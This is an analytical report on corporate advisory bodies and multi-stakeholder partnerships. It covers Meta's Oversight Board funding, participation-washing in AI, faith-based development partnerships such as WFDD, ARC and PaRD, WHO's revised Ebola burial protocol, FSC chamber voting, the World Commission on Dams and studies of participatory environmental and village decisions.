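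Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already put in, but it can decline to add more. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. In spring 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying altogether after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs.

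On 28 May the board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced a further $13 million in funding, which he said in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* secured the board's operations through 2028. The sum is less than half of one year's funding under the 2024 promise. The board was still criticising Meta in public that autumn, Combs (2026) reported on 20 October in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*. Meta blamed the removals on technical glitches.

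The trust seems to have given the board time that Twitter's council did not have. Even if Meta lost interest in the board, it could not abruptly close it by email, as Twitter did with its council. A developer could make a similar arrangement with religious communities by paying several years' costs into a trust at the start. The communities could then keep meeting, hire an engineer to test new models, and publish what they found even after the company had lost interest. The payment would not oblige the developer to change anything, and when the money ran out the communities would again depend on the company or need another donor.

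### Objections recorded as feedback

An advisory body can also survive for years without its objections affecting any decision. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned machine-learning researchers about this in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, which helped establish the term participation-washing. They were concerned about projects that take people's knowledge and work and give little in return. In *Power to the People?*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022), including Iason Gabriel, raised the related danger of co-optation. A company can use the presence of outsiders to legitimize a decision that they had no chance to contest.

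Fernando Delgado and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 80 papers on participatory AI. According to Pandey and Saxena's summary in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), most of the projects consulted people, or proxies for them, as sources of information and left the decisions to the developers. This suggests that developers rarely share decisions with participants, even in projects whose designers call them participatory.

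Pandey and Saxena suggest why critics keep finding the same problem. Institutions must document participation to prove it took place, and they choose the categories for those records before anyone speaks. A form with spaces for attendance, concerns and suggestions can record a request for better privacy, but it has no space for "don't build this". They call this the "legibility trap" and argue that it doesn't depend on bad faith, so kinder facilitators and more detailed records won't remove it.

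To test the idea, they analysed 22 documents on three uses of technology by American public agencies. For each document, they asked who appeared as a speaker, what words described the public's contribution, how officials justified their decision, where the public's views appeared, and what the document left out that people had said elsewhere.

| Case | What officials recorded | What they left out, rejected or refused | What outsiders could enforce |
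|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County: software that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment | Meetings with "stakeholders" and questions about data | The objection that the software treats poverty as a danger to children | Nothing |
| Detroit: facial recognition for the police | Opposition to the contract, followed by a vote to extend it | The demand to stop using it on a mostly Black population | Since 2021, a hearing and a council vote on new technology, except in emergencies that the police define |
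| Oakland: approval of police surveillance equipment | The commission's reviews and annual reports | The privacy commission's requests for police documents | A review by the commission before the council can approve a purchase |

In its official answers to common questions, Allegheny County says that community engagement was "a priority" and that it held six meetings on the project. Another document lists caseworkers, service providers, foundations and a family court judge among the participants. None of the 22 documents mentions the families whom the software would score taking part. In separate research, such families had questioned the use of poverty as a sign of risk, but the county's records do not show that anyone considered this objection. The county used "the community" to refer to the professionals, so it could truthfully report that it had consulted the community.

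The Detroit case fits the theory less well. In 2020 an activist, Tawana Petty, told the city council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councillor who voted to extend the contract said that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena say the council turned Petty's charge of structural racism into a preference that it could outweigh. But the councillor may have understood the charge as she meant it and disagreed.

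Oakland did better, and Pandey and Saxena credit four conditions. The law limited what the city could do before any meeting took place, the commission was independent of the police, the city had to show that a technology's benefits outweighed its costs, and the police had to report every year. The commission only makes recommendations, but it has an advantage over Axon's ethics board because the law requires the city to consult it. So when the police failed to provide documents, a local group could sue, whereas Friedman had only been able to beg. Even so, the commission struggled, since its nine volunteers had no full-time staff to get information from city departments.

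Pandey and Saxena chose three American cases for their differences, so the study can't show how often such filtering happens. Two coders who share a theory may also interpret the same omission in the same way. Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by a public AI system over which good design methods alone, without outside legal power, gave a community real control, but they found no such system.

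In a Montreal project described in *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) spent two years working with 30 community organisations, condensed 634 of their concepts into six criteria for a good public space, and collected 37,710 comparisons of street images. He used these to retrain an image generator. In 2,100 further comparisons, residents preferred the retrained model 700 times and the original 300 times, and had no preference 1,100 times. The communities' judgements clearly influenced the model, but comparing two pictures doesn't let people object to the use of image generators in city planning or control how a city uses the model.

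AI developers run the same risk when they record what religious guests tell them. Suppose a humanist celebrant objects to machine condolences altogether. A note-taker looking for improvements to the model might write, "Participants stressed the importance of a sincere tone." The company's records would then list the celebrant as a contributor to a feature she opposed. The moderators of the public constitution experiment created a milder version of this problem when they discarded requests that a constitution couldn't carry out. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping a separate list of objections to the product itself, in the speakers' own words, and having each speaker check her entry before anyone decides how to respond.

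### Why quiet successes are hard to find

People know about these bodies largely because they ended badly or nearly did. When an adviser talks a company out of a product, the public usually never hears of it, and confidentiality may prevent the adviser from mentioning it. The nine members who left Axon's board listed their earlier successes in their resignation statement. If the board had kept meeting amicably, fewer people would have had reason to read about the social media tool that Axon withdrew.

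An advisory council can also fail quietly, meeting less and less often until it stops, with no petition or resignation letter for a researcher to find. The known cases therefore show how these relationships can break down, but not how often they do. Finding that out would require listing all the outside bodies that technology companies announced in, say, 2018, including the obscure ones, and checking which of them still meet and can name a decision they changed.

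## Histories of religious partnerships in development and conservation

Development banks, UN agencies and conservation charities began working with religious bodies decades before AI companies did. Their partnerships are old enough to show what happens when a founder retires or a donor leaves. Most accounts of these partnerships come from the people who ran them, who know the disputes best but have reason to describe their own work favorably.

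### The World Faiths Development Dialogue

In February 1998 James Wolfensohn, the president of the World Bank, and George Carey, the Archbishop of Canterbury, met religious leaders at Lambeth Palace in London to discuss poverty. A World Bank press release had announced leaders from nine faiths, and about 30 came. Carey and Wolfensohn (1998) said in their closing statement, *World faiths and development*, that a "deep moral concern" had brought everyone together. The Independent's *World Bank finds God* called the statement "positively soporific" and remarked that it had to suit Baha'is, Jains and Taoists as well as the Bank's free-market economists.

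The two hosts wanted the dialogue to lead to joint work against poverty. At a second meeting, in Washington in November 1999, participants heard about new interfaith projects in Ethiopia and Tanzania, according to the Baha'i newsletter *One Country*. They agreed to set up a small permanent institution, the World Faiths Development Dialogue (WFDD). In the Berkley Center's *Understandings of Development Should Encompass Religion*, Wolfensohn recalls his surprise when the Bank's executive directors, who represent its member governments, then "raised a host of objections". He went ahead after long consultations, but says the hesitation about religion left the project "frankly stymied".

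Katherine Marshall, whom Wolfensohn had enlisted to support the dialogue, also remembers resistance from the Bank's managers. In *The Banker and the Archbishop*, Marshall (2020) writes that their objections concerned the core of the Bank's mission and its relations with those in power. Elsewhere she describes the objections as a belief that religion was divisive, dangerous and in decline. Wolfensohn responded by presenting the work as a matter of values and ethics, not of spreading any faith. This made it easier to defend to governments, but it also meant describing what believers had to offer in terms a secular bank already accepted.

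His allies included the Aga Khan, Prince Hassan of Jordan and Michel Camdessus, who then ran the International Monetary Fund. Marshall calls them "like-inclined". Such people can speak directly to finance ministers, but poor believers had no part in choosing them. The Aga Khan also gave the project substantial money in its early years, according to the Berkley Center's *A Special Partnership*, so a project started by the Bank's president depended partly on a religious leader's funding.

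WFDD continued after both founders left office, largely because it moved out of the Bank. By June 2009 it was a separate legal entity with offices at Georgetown University's Berkley Center and formal ties to both the university and the Bank, according to its short history (WFDD, 2009). Its later work covers gender, health, education and conflict, and the European Union funded one project that it ran with seven other organisations. Marshall became its executive director and has provided much of the continuity.

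WFDD has mainly produced conferences, case studies and contacts. Marshall believes the dialogue exposed the Bank's "blinkers and arrogance" and that other institutions have since followed its lead. She was in a good position to see attitudes change, but in her tribute to Wolfensohn she doesn't name a loan that the Bank changed as a result. Wolfensohn, the Bank's president, strongly supported the dialogue but could not persuade the Bank's directors to want it, and they had more control than he did over what the Bank did with the advice.

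### The Alliance of Religions and Conservation

The conservation charity WWF brought religious leaders to Assisi, Italy, in 1986. Its president, Prince Philip, then persuaded WWF to run a programme with the faiths for nine years under Martin Palmer, and later suggested a separate organisation. That organisation, the Alliance of Religions and Conservation (ARC), began work in 1995 with Palmer in charge. FaithInvest, which grew out of ARC, says that many faiths first considered the environment as a religious issue at Assisi.

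ARC helped religious groups write their own environmental plans instead of asking them to endorse one. In 2012, 27 groups from sub-Saharan Africa presented long-term commitments in Nairobi. A UN official described an earlier round of more than 30 commitments as potentially the biggest civil society movement on climate change in history, according to WordDisk's *Alliance of Religions and Conservation*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. But the number of commitments doesn't show what the groups went on to do, such as how many trees they planted. Measuring the effect would have required revisiting each group some years later and comparing its land with similar land whose owners had made no commitment.

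In 1996 Prince Philip, Palmer and the board agreed that ARC should exist only until the environment had become a major concern of the world's religions, according to InfluenceWatch, a website about advocacy groups. They closed it in June 2019. Silene's *The Alliance of Religions and Conservation will be closing* (2019) quotes Palmer as saying that it was closing "for the best of possible reasons", because it had done what it set out to do. According to the notice, hardly anyone in a key position still doubted the connection between religion and the environment.

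ARC judged its own success against a goal about attitudes, and it has a fair case that it met that goal. Pope Francis devoted an encyclical to the environment in 2015, which would have seemed strange in 1986, though he might well have written it without ARC. ARC made no claims about forests or emissions in its closure notice.

Some of ARC's work continued at FaithInvest, which started in September 2019, three months after ARC closed. In 2017 ARC had held a meeting in Zug, Switzerland, on religious investments, where the participants agreed unanimously that they needed a new body to help faiths invest in line with their values. In *FaithInvest's Interim Chief Executive Martin Palmer reflects on 2020*, Palmer (2020) wrote that he and several colleagues had moved over from ARC with their friends, contacts and experience. ARC's papers and library went to the University of Bath, which describes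 them in its Archives' *ARC catalogue*.

Closing by agreement spared ARC a slow decline and let its staff prepare a successor while the organisation still existed. But its relationships with religious leaders seem to have carried over to FaithInvest because the people who held them moved there. If Palmer had retired in 2019, FaithInvest would have inherited only a contact list and a library. It also has a narrower purpose than ARC had, so a temple that wanted help with a polluted river rather than its share portfolio would need to look elsewhere.

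### Religious programmes at the UN Environment Programme

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started its own initiative, Faith for Earth, in 2017. Its three broad aims were to bring religious leaders into environmental policy as advocates, to make religious organisations' investments and property greener, and to give those organisations scientific knowledge they could use.

The Interfaith Rainforest Initiative, which began in Oslo the same year, had a more specific purpose. UNEP, Norway's government and groups such as Religions for Peace and the World Council of Churches wanted religious and Indigenous leaders to help stop tropical deforestation. They chose Brazil, Colombia, Peru, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which together hold most of the world's tropical forest. Norway, already a large funder of forest protection, paid for much of the initiative. The choice of countries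 was sensible, but it meant that a distant government and a UN agency had set the goal before most of the local clergy heard of it.

Satellite data on tree cover reveals little about what religious leaders contributed, even though it should make this initiative easier to evaluate than a dialogue about values. Deforestation fell sharply in Brazil and Colombia in 2023, for instance, after both countries had elected new governments that promised to reduce it. Sermons may have helped to create public support for those policies, but to show that, researchers would need to compare districts where clergy took part with similar districts where they didn't.

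The UN programmes' publicity is better documented. At the UN climate conference in Dubai in 2023, Faith for Earth, the Muslim Council of Elders and others organised the first Faith Pavilion, a venue for religious groups. Singh (2025), in *Multi-stakeholder Partnerships in Global Affairs*, cites a public relations firm that counted more than 4,000 articles mentioning the pavilion. He also points out that only governments make decisions at these conferences. Religious and other civil society groups may give advice beforehand, but they usually have no say when ministers settle the text.

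### PaRD and its one funder

The International Partnership on Religion and Sustainable Development (PaRD) brings together governments, international organisations, universities and religious groups to discuss development. Germany's development ministry (BMZ) led its creation in 2016. The World Bank and the American aid agency USAID were among the other partners, according to PaRD's *Shahin Ashraf MBE* (2026). GIZ, the company that carries out German aid projects, hosts the secretariat, which Khushwant Singh runs.

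Organisations can join for free, but PaRD gives them no funding. Applicants must be legally registered or explain why they aren't, and they promise to attend the annual forum and take part in at least one working group. Under PaRD's membership criteria, a recommendation from a member improves an applicant's chances, which probably favours groups that members already know. Memberships belong to organisations rather than individuals, and *A Brief Guide to New Members* (2025) asks any contact person who leaves to name a successor, which helps protect the partnership against staff turnover.

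PaRD at first allowed only governments to be "members" and called non-governmental organisations "partners". Singh says civil society groups saw this as a massive imbalance, and PaRD abolished the distinction after intensive debates. Its board then had three seats for governments, three for international bodies, six for religious and other civil groups and one for a university, with Singh attending by virtue of his post. The board decides by consensus. The changes gave civil society groups more formal power, and Singh reports hardly any complaints since. But he also warns that the main funders of such partnerships can dominate them, and equal votes don't prevent this, because a funder may leave.

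An outsider can trace a few of PaRD's results. Its members wrote guidelines on mental health support for refugee and migrant children that take account of the children's faith. Singh says members used these guidelines to improve policies in their own countries, but gives no example. The German government considered PaRD's recommendations on religious freedom in its official report on the subject, but the ministry that published the report also funds PaRD. Singh acknowledges that it is hard to show that a partnership makes a difference, because it would have to show that its members achieved more together than they would have separately.

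PaRD had 105 members, including observers, when the World Evangelical Alliance joined in 2019, according to Bonner Querschnitte's *Interreligious Platform for Sustainable Development* (2019). By July 2025 it had more than 180. Attendance at its annual forum has fallen, from over 160 people in 2022 to about 100 in 2023 and about 80 in 2025. More than 350 came in 2024, but PaRD shared that event with a larger interfaith forum. Even if each of the 80 people in 2025 had represented a different member, over half the members would have sent nobody. Joining is free, so the number of members is weak evidence of how many organisations still care.

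Meanwhile, PaRD was losing the governments that were supposed to help fund it. In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, and within weeks Catholic Relief Services, which had relied on USAID for about half its budget, began laying off staff. The United States closed USAID that July. European governments, including Germany's, were also cutting aid.

At PaRD's assembly in Istanbul that October, the ministry's representative, Berthold Weig, said that one option was to end the partnership, since nobody else was helping to pay for it (PaRD, 2025). But he said Germany would continue "precisely because no one else is co-financing". Members also agreed that participation in the working groups had been uneven.

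The new board shows a similar retreat by governments. PaRD lists two governments as members, Germany and Indonesia, and two international bodies, both parts of the African Union. Religious and civil groups hold seven of the other seats, and a university holds one. Neither the World Bank nor any UN agency has a seat. Religious groups now hold a majority of the votes, but the partnership is meant to connect them with governments, so it needs governments to take part.

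Singh advises other partnerships to find several sources of money early and to give the work a permanent place in a ministry, so that it doesn't depend on one interested official. PaRD has done better at securing a place in a ministry than at finding several sources of money. Its current strategy ends at the end of 2026, and PaRD's *Articles & News* reports that members met in Bangkok that October to explore how the partnership could continue.

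Several speakers in Bangkok talked about religious money. PaRD cites a rough estimate that faith-inspired giving amounts to a trillion dollars a year, little of which is connected to official aid. An agency with less money of its own has an interest in such giving. Religious groups would gain influence if they became funders, though the richest would gain the most.

### How clergy helped to change the Ebola burial rules

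Most of these partnerships produced statements and meetings, so it is hard to see what religious advice changed. Its effect is much easier to see in the revision of burial rules during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The body of a person who dies of Ebola still contains a great deal of virus, and mourners caught the disease when they washed or touched their dead.

Teams in protective suits took over burials, and some communities resisted them, at times violently. In August 2014 Liberia's president ordered the cremation of everyone in Monrovia who died of suspected Ebola. Demand for treatment beds then dropped, and CIDRAP's *Revamped WHO burial protocols underscore dignity, religious practices* reports that officials suspected families of nursing patients at home and burying them secretly to avoid cremation. If they were right, the order was causing the kind of contact with Ebola victims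 that it was meant to prevent.

The World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote its burial instructions with the Red Cross and four religious organisations: the World Council of Churches, Islamic Relief, Caritas and World Vision. It also asked religious leaders in the affected countries what a "dignified burial" meant to Muslims and Christians, and anthropologists suggested safe substitutes for touching and bathing the dead. WHO made the main changes in response to specific requests. Its *How to conduct safe and dignified burial of a patient* (2014) sets out the revised procedure in 12 steps, from the burial team's arrival in the village to its return.

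| What mourners or clergy wanted | What the new protocol allowed |
|---|---|
| To wash a Muslim's body | No washing, but a dry ablution and a shroud |
| To see the dead person | The family may view the body |
| To hold a funeral | Clergy may pray, and relatives may help to dig the grave and throw the first soil |
| To find the grave again | The team labels it |
| To have a say in the arrangements | The team meets the family without protective suits and asks about their wishes |

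Washing the body was the hardest of these requests, because it was both a religious duty and one of the most dangerous things a relative could do. Rehanah Sadiq, a Muslim hospital chaplain from Birmingham who advised WHO, explained that Islamic legal rulings clearly waived the duty for people who died of Ebola. Families still needed a rite, such as dry ablution, in which clean earth or sand replaces water. WHO's doctors could tell families that washing was deadly, but they had no authority to assure a son that he had done right by his father without it.

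The religious advisers helped separate the dangerous acts from the other customs that burial teams had been preventing, so the health experts did not have to accept more risk. *Key Considerations*, a guide for health campaigns from SBCC Implementation Kits, states that there is no reason to forbid a custom that involves no washing and no touching. The guide also warns burial teams not to bring black body bags to Muslim communities. A white bag protects people from the virus just as well, so teams could respect this wish without adding risk, but they would not have known about it without asking.

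According to Caritas Internationalis' *New Ebola burials reflect religious concerns* (2014), the protocol reflected "some" of the concerns people had raised. It gave specific instructions only for Muslim and Christian burials, although many people in the region also follow older traditions with their own burial rites, and these traditions had no international charity that WHO could invite.

There is strong evidence that religious advice changed WHO's rule on Ebola burials and much weaker evidence that the change saved lives. When it announced the protocol, WHO (2014) said that at least 20% of new infections happened at burials, but this figure doesn't measure how many infections the protocol prevented. Pierre Formenty, one of WHO's Ebola experts, predicted on the day the protocol came out that involving families and offering dry ablution would "make a significant difference".

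Later research supports safe burials in general. Tiffany and colleagues (2017) traced people who had attended unsafe burials and estimated that the Red Cross's burial programme prevented between 1,400 and 10,500 infections. The estimate covers the whole programme, including burials that followed the older rules, so it doesn't isolate the infections prevented because prayers, shrouds and labelled graves made families willing to call a burial team.

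The protocol's effect is even harder to work out because cases in Liberia were already falling when WHO published it, as treatment centres opened and frightened people changed their behaviour. A proper test would have required introducing the new rules in some districts a few weeks before others and counting secret burials in both. Nobody could reasonably have asked WHO to delay kinder rules during an epidemic for the sake of a cleaner experiment. The best argument for the protocol is therefore that its likely benefit was large and its additions, such as a label on a grave, cost very little.

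### Whose goals the partnerships serve

In the Ebola case, WHO set the goal before consulting any clergy, and nobody objected because the clergy also wanted the epidemic to end. Critics think agencies set goals before consulting religious groups even when the goal is open to dispute. Ben Jones and Marie Juul Petersen (2011), in *Instrumental, Narrow, Normative?*, reviewed research on religion and development and found that much of it was about how religion could help agencies do what they already wanted to do. Researchers also concentrated on faith-based organisations, which tend to resemble other charities, and took the agencies' own idea of development for granted.

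Séverine Deneulin and Masooda Bano (2009) argue in *Religion in Development* that religious traditions have their own accounts of a good life, and therefore their own views about what counts as development. An agency that asks an imam to promote vaccination is asking for his influence, but not for his opinion on whether the village is becoming a better place to live. Deneulin and Bano want a dialogue between secular and religious traditions in which either side might change its mind about the goals of development as well as the methods.

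A June 2026 lecture by Fuechtjohann (2026), who works on religion at the German aid agency GIZ, provides some evidence for the critics. *Religion Matters! in international Cooperation* argued for cooperating with religious actors because people trust them, they can provide "credibility, acceptance and legitimation", and they reach places where governments are absent. These are good reasons, but mostly for using religious actors as messengers.

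One GIZ project on migration in Ethiopia and Nigeria aimed to improve how people talk about migrants. Reportedly, 447 religious representatives received training, 1,543 people got psychological and social support, and 355 got small grants and started businesses. These figures measure the services the churches delivered, but not whether anybody spoke differently about migrants. Women made up about two thirds of the people who got support but only a fifth of the religious representatives trained.

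Even religious freedom can be treated as a means to something else. Singh reports that participants at a 2022 PaRD meeting said their most important shared insight was that more freedom of religion makes the UN's development goals easier to reach. A persecuted minority would presumably want to be free whether or not this helped to meet those goals.

The suspicion that agencies prefer agreeable partners is harder to check. PaRD's board approves new members according to set criteria, and its secretariat may decline to circulate material that doesn't fit the partnership's objectives. Any network needs rules like these, and they needn't be a sign of bad faith. But a church that regards the UN's goals on gender as mistaken probably wouldn't apply, and PaRD would then have no record of excluding it. Singh mentions the misuse of religion for political and missionary purposes only in a footnote,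 as beyond the scope of his article.

Agencies reply that the goals are shared. According to Fuechtjohann's slides, common values can help in reaching "common targets", and many religious groups were running schools and clinics long before there was an aid industry. A Muslim charity that wants to feed people isn't a tool merely because a ministry wants the same thing. Marshall adds that the World Bank's dialogue did raise questions about the goals of development. Singh would like PaRD to support a measure of well-being to set against economic growth, which would change those goals.

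The reply is most convincing where both sides already agree, and weaker where religious groups wanted agencies to do something they had not planned. In the same years as Wolfensohn's dialogue, churches were central to Jubilee 2000, a campaign for rich countries and lenders, including the World Bank, to cancel the debts of the poorest countries. It was named after the biblical year in which creditors release their debtors. In May 1998 tens of thousands of supporters formed a human chain around a summit in Birmingham, and a year later the leading industrial nations agreed to much larger debt relief. They also had economic reasons, so the campaign doesn't deserve all the credit. But the religious groups in it pressed lenders to change their policy, mainly from outside. PaRD couldn't run such a campaign because, under its own rules, it doesn't advocate policies to governments.

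## Comparative studies and field trials of multi-stakeholder programmes

Measuring how often partnerships fail requires a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. The United Nations has one, a register that grew to more than 340 multi-stakeholder programmes after the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg. These programmes are lasting arrangements in which companies, civil groups, affected communities and sometimes states set or carry out norms together. Researchers later checked what had become of the registered programmes. Others have compared standard-setting bodies and environmental decisions, and economists have used lotteries to decide which villages would get a participatory programme.

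### What became of the Johannesburg partnerships

Pattberg and Widerberg report in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (2015) that about 38% of the partnerships had produced little or no measurable output more than five years after they began. Another 86 were active, but their activities had no direct connection with their announced goals. Altogether, 211 of the 340 partnerships in the register were inactive, had no output or were doing something other than what they had promised.

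Even this may overstate the partnerships' success, because the researchers counted outputs. A partnership that promised workshops on clean stoves could pass the test by holding them, even if nobody bought a stove.

Few of the partnerships had the means to do much. About 30% seemed to have staff, 23% had office space, 15% mentioned a budget plan, and 5% disclosed a memorandum of understanding. Some may have had more than they disclosed, but by 2015 the register had shrunk to 196 entries.

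Pattberg and Widerberg found that groups normally left out of diplomacy remained marginal in the partnerships, although supporters had hoped to bring them in. They also found little support for the fear that business would take over, since governments and international organisations led most of the partnerships. Some partnerships, however, used their place on the register to gain UN recognition for disputed technologies such as nuclear energy and biofuels.

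*Explaining Variation in the Effectiveness of Transnational Energy Partnerships* (Szulecki, Pattberg and Biermann, 2011) examines why some of the 46 partnerships that dealt with energy did better than others. It looks closely at ten, five that appeared to be the most effective and five that were running but achieved less. According to Pattberg and Widerberg's summary, formal organisations with their own full-time staff did better than loose networks, such as those whose secretariat sits inside another institution, as PaRD's does. Ten cases can't establish that staff made the partnerships more effective, since donors are also more willing to pay for staff when a partnership is already doing well.

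Pattberg and Widerberg also list nine conditions for success, including suitable partners, precise goals, steady funding and regular evaluation. They took the conditions from earlier research and discussed them with large civil society organisations, but didn't test them on new cases. Some are hard to act on. For example, most studies call leadership essential but don't explain how to get it. Others may conflict. Some researchers favour a small governing board of major donors because it can decide quickly, but Pattberg and Widerberg warn that large differences in power damage trust among members. They say nobody has yet worked out how the nine conditions interact.

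Success also depends on the problem a partnership chooses, and is more likely when members want the same thing and can recognise a solution. Pattberg and Widerberg call the GAVI Alliance, which spreads vaccination, highly effective. Its partners all want children protected, and they can count the doses. A partnership whose members disagree about the goal might do everything on the list and still achieve little. Since 2015 researchers have written guidebooks and added more conditions, but partnerships have continued to struggle to bring about large changes.

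### Forty initiatives that set standards

Setting standards for companies is harder than running workshops together, because some members of the initiative must accept limits on their own conduct. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed forty standard-setting initiatives after a decade of research. Each has a governing body drawn from several kinds of stakeholder, international standards that affect human rights, and a way of checking compliance, such as inspections or a complaints procedure.

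It concluded that "this grand experiment has failed", in a passage reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* (2020). The organisation found that the initiatives did not effectively hold companies accountable, protect people from abuses or get victims a remedy. It still thought they could be important, even necessary, for learning, dialogue and building trust. A trade unionist might therefore find such a forum useful for explaining a problem to a company but not for making the company fix it.

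The review covered the initiatives' standards, their inspection and complaints systems, and evidence of their effects. This is a good way to assess whether an initiative could detect an abuse and act on it, but a weaker way to assess whether workers are better off, which would require comparing member factories with similar non-member factories.

A response that the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic published in *Rethinking MSIs* argued against abandoning the initiatives, observing that the events of 2020 had also exposed fatal weaknesses in national and global governance. If a government can't protect workers either, closing a weak initiative may leave them with less protection. But a weak initiative does harm if a company cites its membership to argue against a law.

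### How a chamber can block a decision

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) gives outside groups more power than most multi-stakeholder programmes do. Environmental groups, businesses and others founded it in 1993 to certify well-managed forests, and the FSC label appears on timber and paper. Pattberg and Widerberg cite it and GAVI as highly effective partnerships.

Each FSC member belongs to one of three chambers. The environmental chamber consists mainly of conservation groups, the social chamber includes trade unions and Indigenous organisations, and the economic chamber consists mainly of businesses. Each chamber has a third of the total vote, however many members it has. Within each chamber, half of the vote belongs to members from richer countries ("North") and half to members from poorer ones ("South"). Members try to reach consensus, but if they vote, a motion needs more than half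 of the vote in every chamber.

Suppose members vote on a motion to ban logging in one type of old forest. In the environmental and social chambers, 90% of the vote is in favour. In the economic chamber, 140 of the 200 northern companies (70%) and ten of the 50 southern companies (20%) vote yes. Overall, 150 of the chamber's 250 companies, or 60%, support the ban. But the northern and southern groups carry equal weight, so the chamber's result is the average of their percentages, 45%.

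| Chamber | Share of the total vote | In favour within the chamber | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | One third | 90% | 30 points |
| Social | One third | 90% | 30 points |
| Economic | One third | 45% | 15 points |
| **Total** | | | **75%** |

The ban fails even though three quarters of the total vote is in favour. If six more southern companies backed it, support in the economic chamber would reach 51% and the ban would pass. The 40 companies can block it because they make up most of one half of a chamber, whereas they would have little chance of doing so in an ordinary vote.

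This is co-decision, since no company can change the rules without the consent of the other chambers, and recruiting more companies wouldn't enlarge the economic chamber's share. But the power to block changes helps whoever prefers the existing rule. If the rule already allows logging in old forests, the companies can keep it by blocking any change, so the environmental groups have to persuade them to accept one.

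Greenpeace International, a founding member of FSC, let its membership lapse in March 2018 despite having voting power. It said that FSC could protect forests and people's rights where the system worked, but that results varied too much between regions. It was especially worried about places with weak democratic institutions and widespread corruption, where it thought certification sometimes served as a tool for extracting timber. It also wanted certifiers to be more open about which forests they had certified. Several national Greenpeace offices kept their memberships.

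Greenpeace's complaint was about what happened in forests after members had voted. In 2014, FSC's members backed stronger protection for large areas of untouched forest, a cause Greenpeace campaigned for. But a motion has no effect until somebody writes it into national standards and an auditor applies it in a forest. Forest companies also choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason not to be too strict. Environmental groups had power over the text of the rules through their seats in the assembly, but they had little power over inspections.

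### An agreement the funders did not adopt

The gap between agreement and practice was even larger for the World Commission on Dams. The World Bank and the conservation union IUCN set it up in 1998, after years of protests against large dams. Its twelve members included Medha Patkar, who led a movement against dams on India's Narmada river, and Göran Lindahl, the head of ABB, an engineering company that supplied equipment for dams. Kader Asmal, a South African minister, chaired it.

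In November 2000 the commission published *Dams and Development*, which all twelve members signed despite their opposed interests, although Patkar added a comment of her own. The commission had surveyed 125 large dams and estimated that dams had displaced between 40 and 80 million people worldwide. It proposed 26 guidelines for future projects. Developers would have to gain public acceptance for a dam, and Indigenous and tribal peoples would have to give their free, prior and informed consent.

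The World Bank welcomed the commission's general values but declined to make the guidelines binding on its own loans, treating them instead as a reference that governments and developers might consult. India and China, two of the biggest dam builders, rejected the report's recommendations. As with Wolfensohn's dialogue with religious leaders, the Bank helped start a discussion, but its members were unwilling to be bound by the result.

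The commissioners agreed with each other, so more discussion among them would not have solved this problem. They had no authority over loans, and the governments that borrow for dams had not promised to accept their decisions. The report did have some influence elsewhere. In 2004 the European Union required member states to ensure that large hydropower projects respected the commission's criteria before companies could use carbon credits from them. A written standard can therefore still have an effect after the people it was mainly meant for reject it, if another institution with power over money adopts it.

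### What hundreds of environmental decisions have in common

These examples suggest that outside groups need power over a decision, not just a place in the discussion. To test this more widely, Jager, Challies and colleagues, in *Participation improves environmental governance*, combined published case studies of public decisions about the environment. Three people scored each case on the same questions so that the team could compare hundreds of cases. The analysis suggested that which interests are represented matters more than how many people take part.

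The team, which includes Jens Newig of Leuphana University in Germany, published a fuller analysis in 2023. It covered 305 cases from 22 Western democracies and separated three aspects of participation: how intensively participants and organisers communicated, how far participants could shape the decision, and how well the process represented different groups. The team then looked at how strong the environmental protections were in the resulting plan, agreement or permit.

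All three aspects made a difference, but participants' power to shape the decision was the most stable predictor of strong protection. Intensive communication was associated with stronger conservation measures, but not with stronger measures to protect people's health from environmental harm. Participants' attitudes to the environment also mattered a great deal, since giving power to people who want to build on a wetland will probably not protect it.

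The agency's own goals could produce the same pattern. A river agency that already wants to restore wetlands may invite environmental groups to share in the decision and then approve a strong plan that it would have approved without them. An earlier analysis of nearly the same set of cases found that the links between participation and environmental standards largely disappeared once researchers allowed for the agency's goals, while the 2023 analysis found that they remained. The later analysis is more complete, but its result deserves some caution because it depends so much on how researchers account for those goals.

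The team could count only cases that somebody had already written up, so the data leave out consultations that no academic thought worth describing. A strong plan also doesn't guarantee good results, and FSC's history shows how much can go wrong when a plan is put into practice in forests.

Researchers have since used this kind of data to compare long-term and short-term environmental problems. Results published in 2025 suggest that for long-term problems, real discussion among participants matters more than simply taking part. This may be because discussion leads people to think about consequences they could ignore in a quick vote, though the same doubts about cause apply.

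### A vote instead of a meeting in Indonesia

Choosing by lottery which villages use a more participatory process can remove the doubt about the agency's intentions, because keen officials will then be about equally common in both groups. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) reports such an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages applying for grants from a national programme, which the government financed with a World Bank loan. Each village could propose two projects (a road or a well, for example), one general and one that only women could choose.

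Villages normally chose their proposals at meetings. About 48 people attended, out of an average village population of 2,200, and most of them were officials, neighbourhood heads and representatives of village groups. Olken assigned 17 villages to hold a secret ballot instead, while the other 32 kept their meetings. Each village's hamlets nominated the options in the same way under both systems. On average, 807 people voted in the ballots, or 79% of those eligible, compared with the 48 or so who attended a meeting.

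Voting hardly changed which general projects villages chose. Villages that held meetings chose a road or bridge 61% of the time, and villages that voted did so 59% of the time. This may be because the small meetings were already choosing roughly what the men of the village wanted. Before the choice, 64% of the men in Olken's survey had said they wanted a road or bridge.

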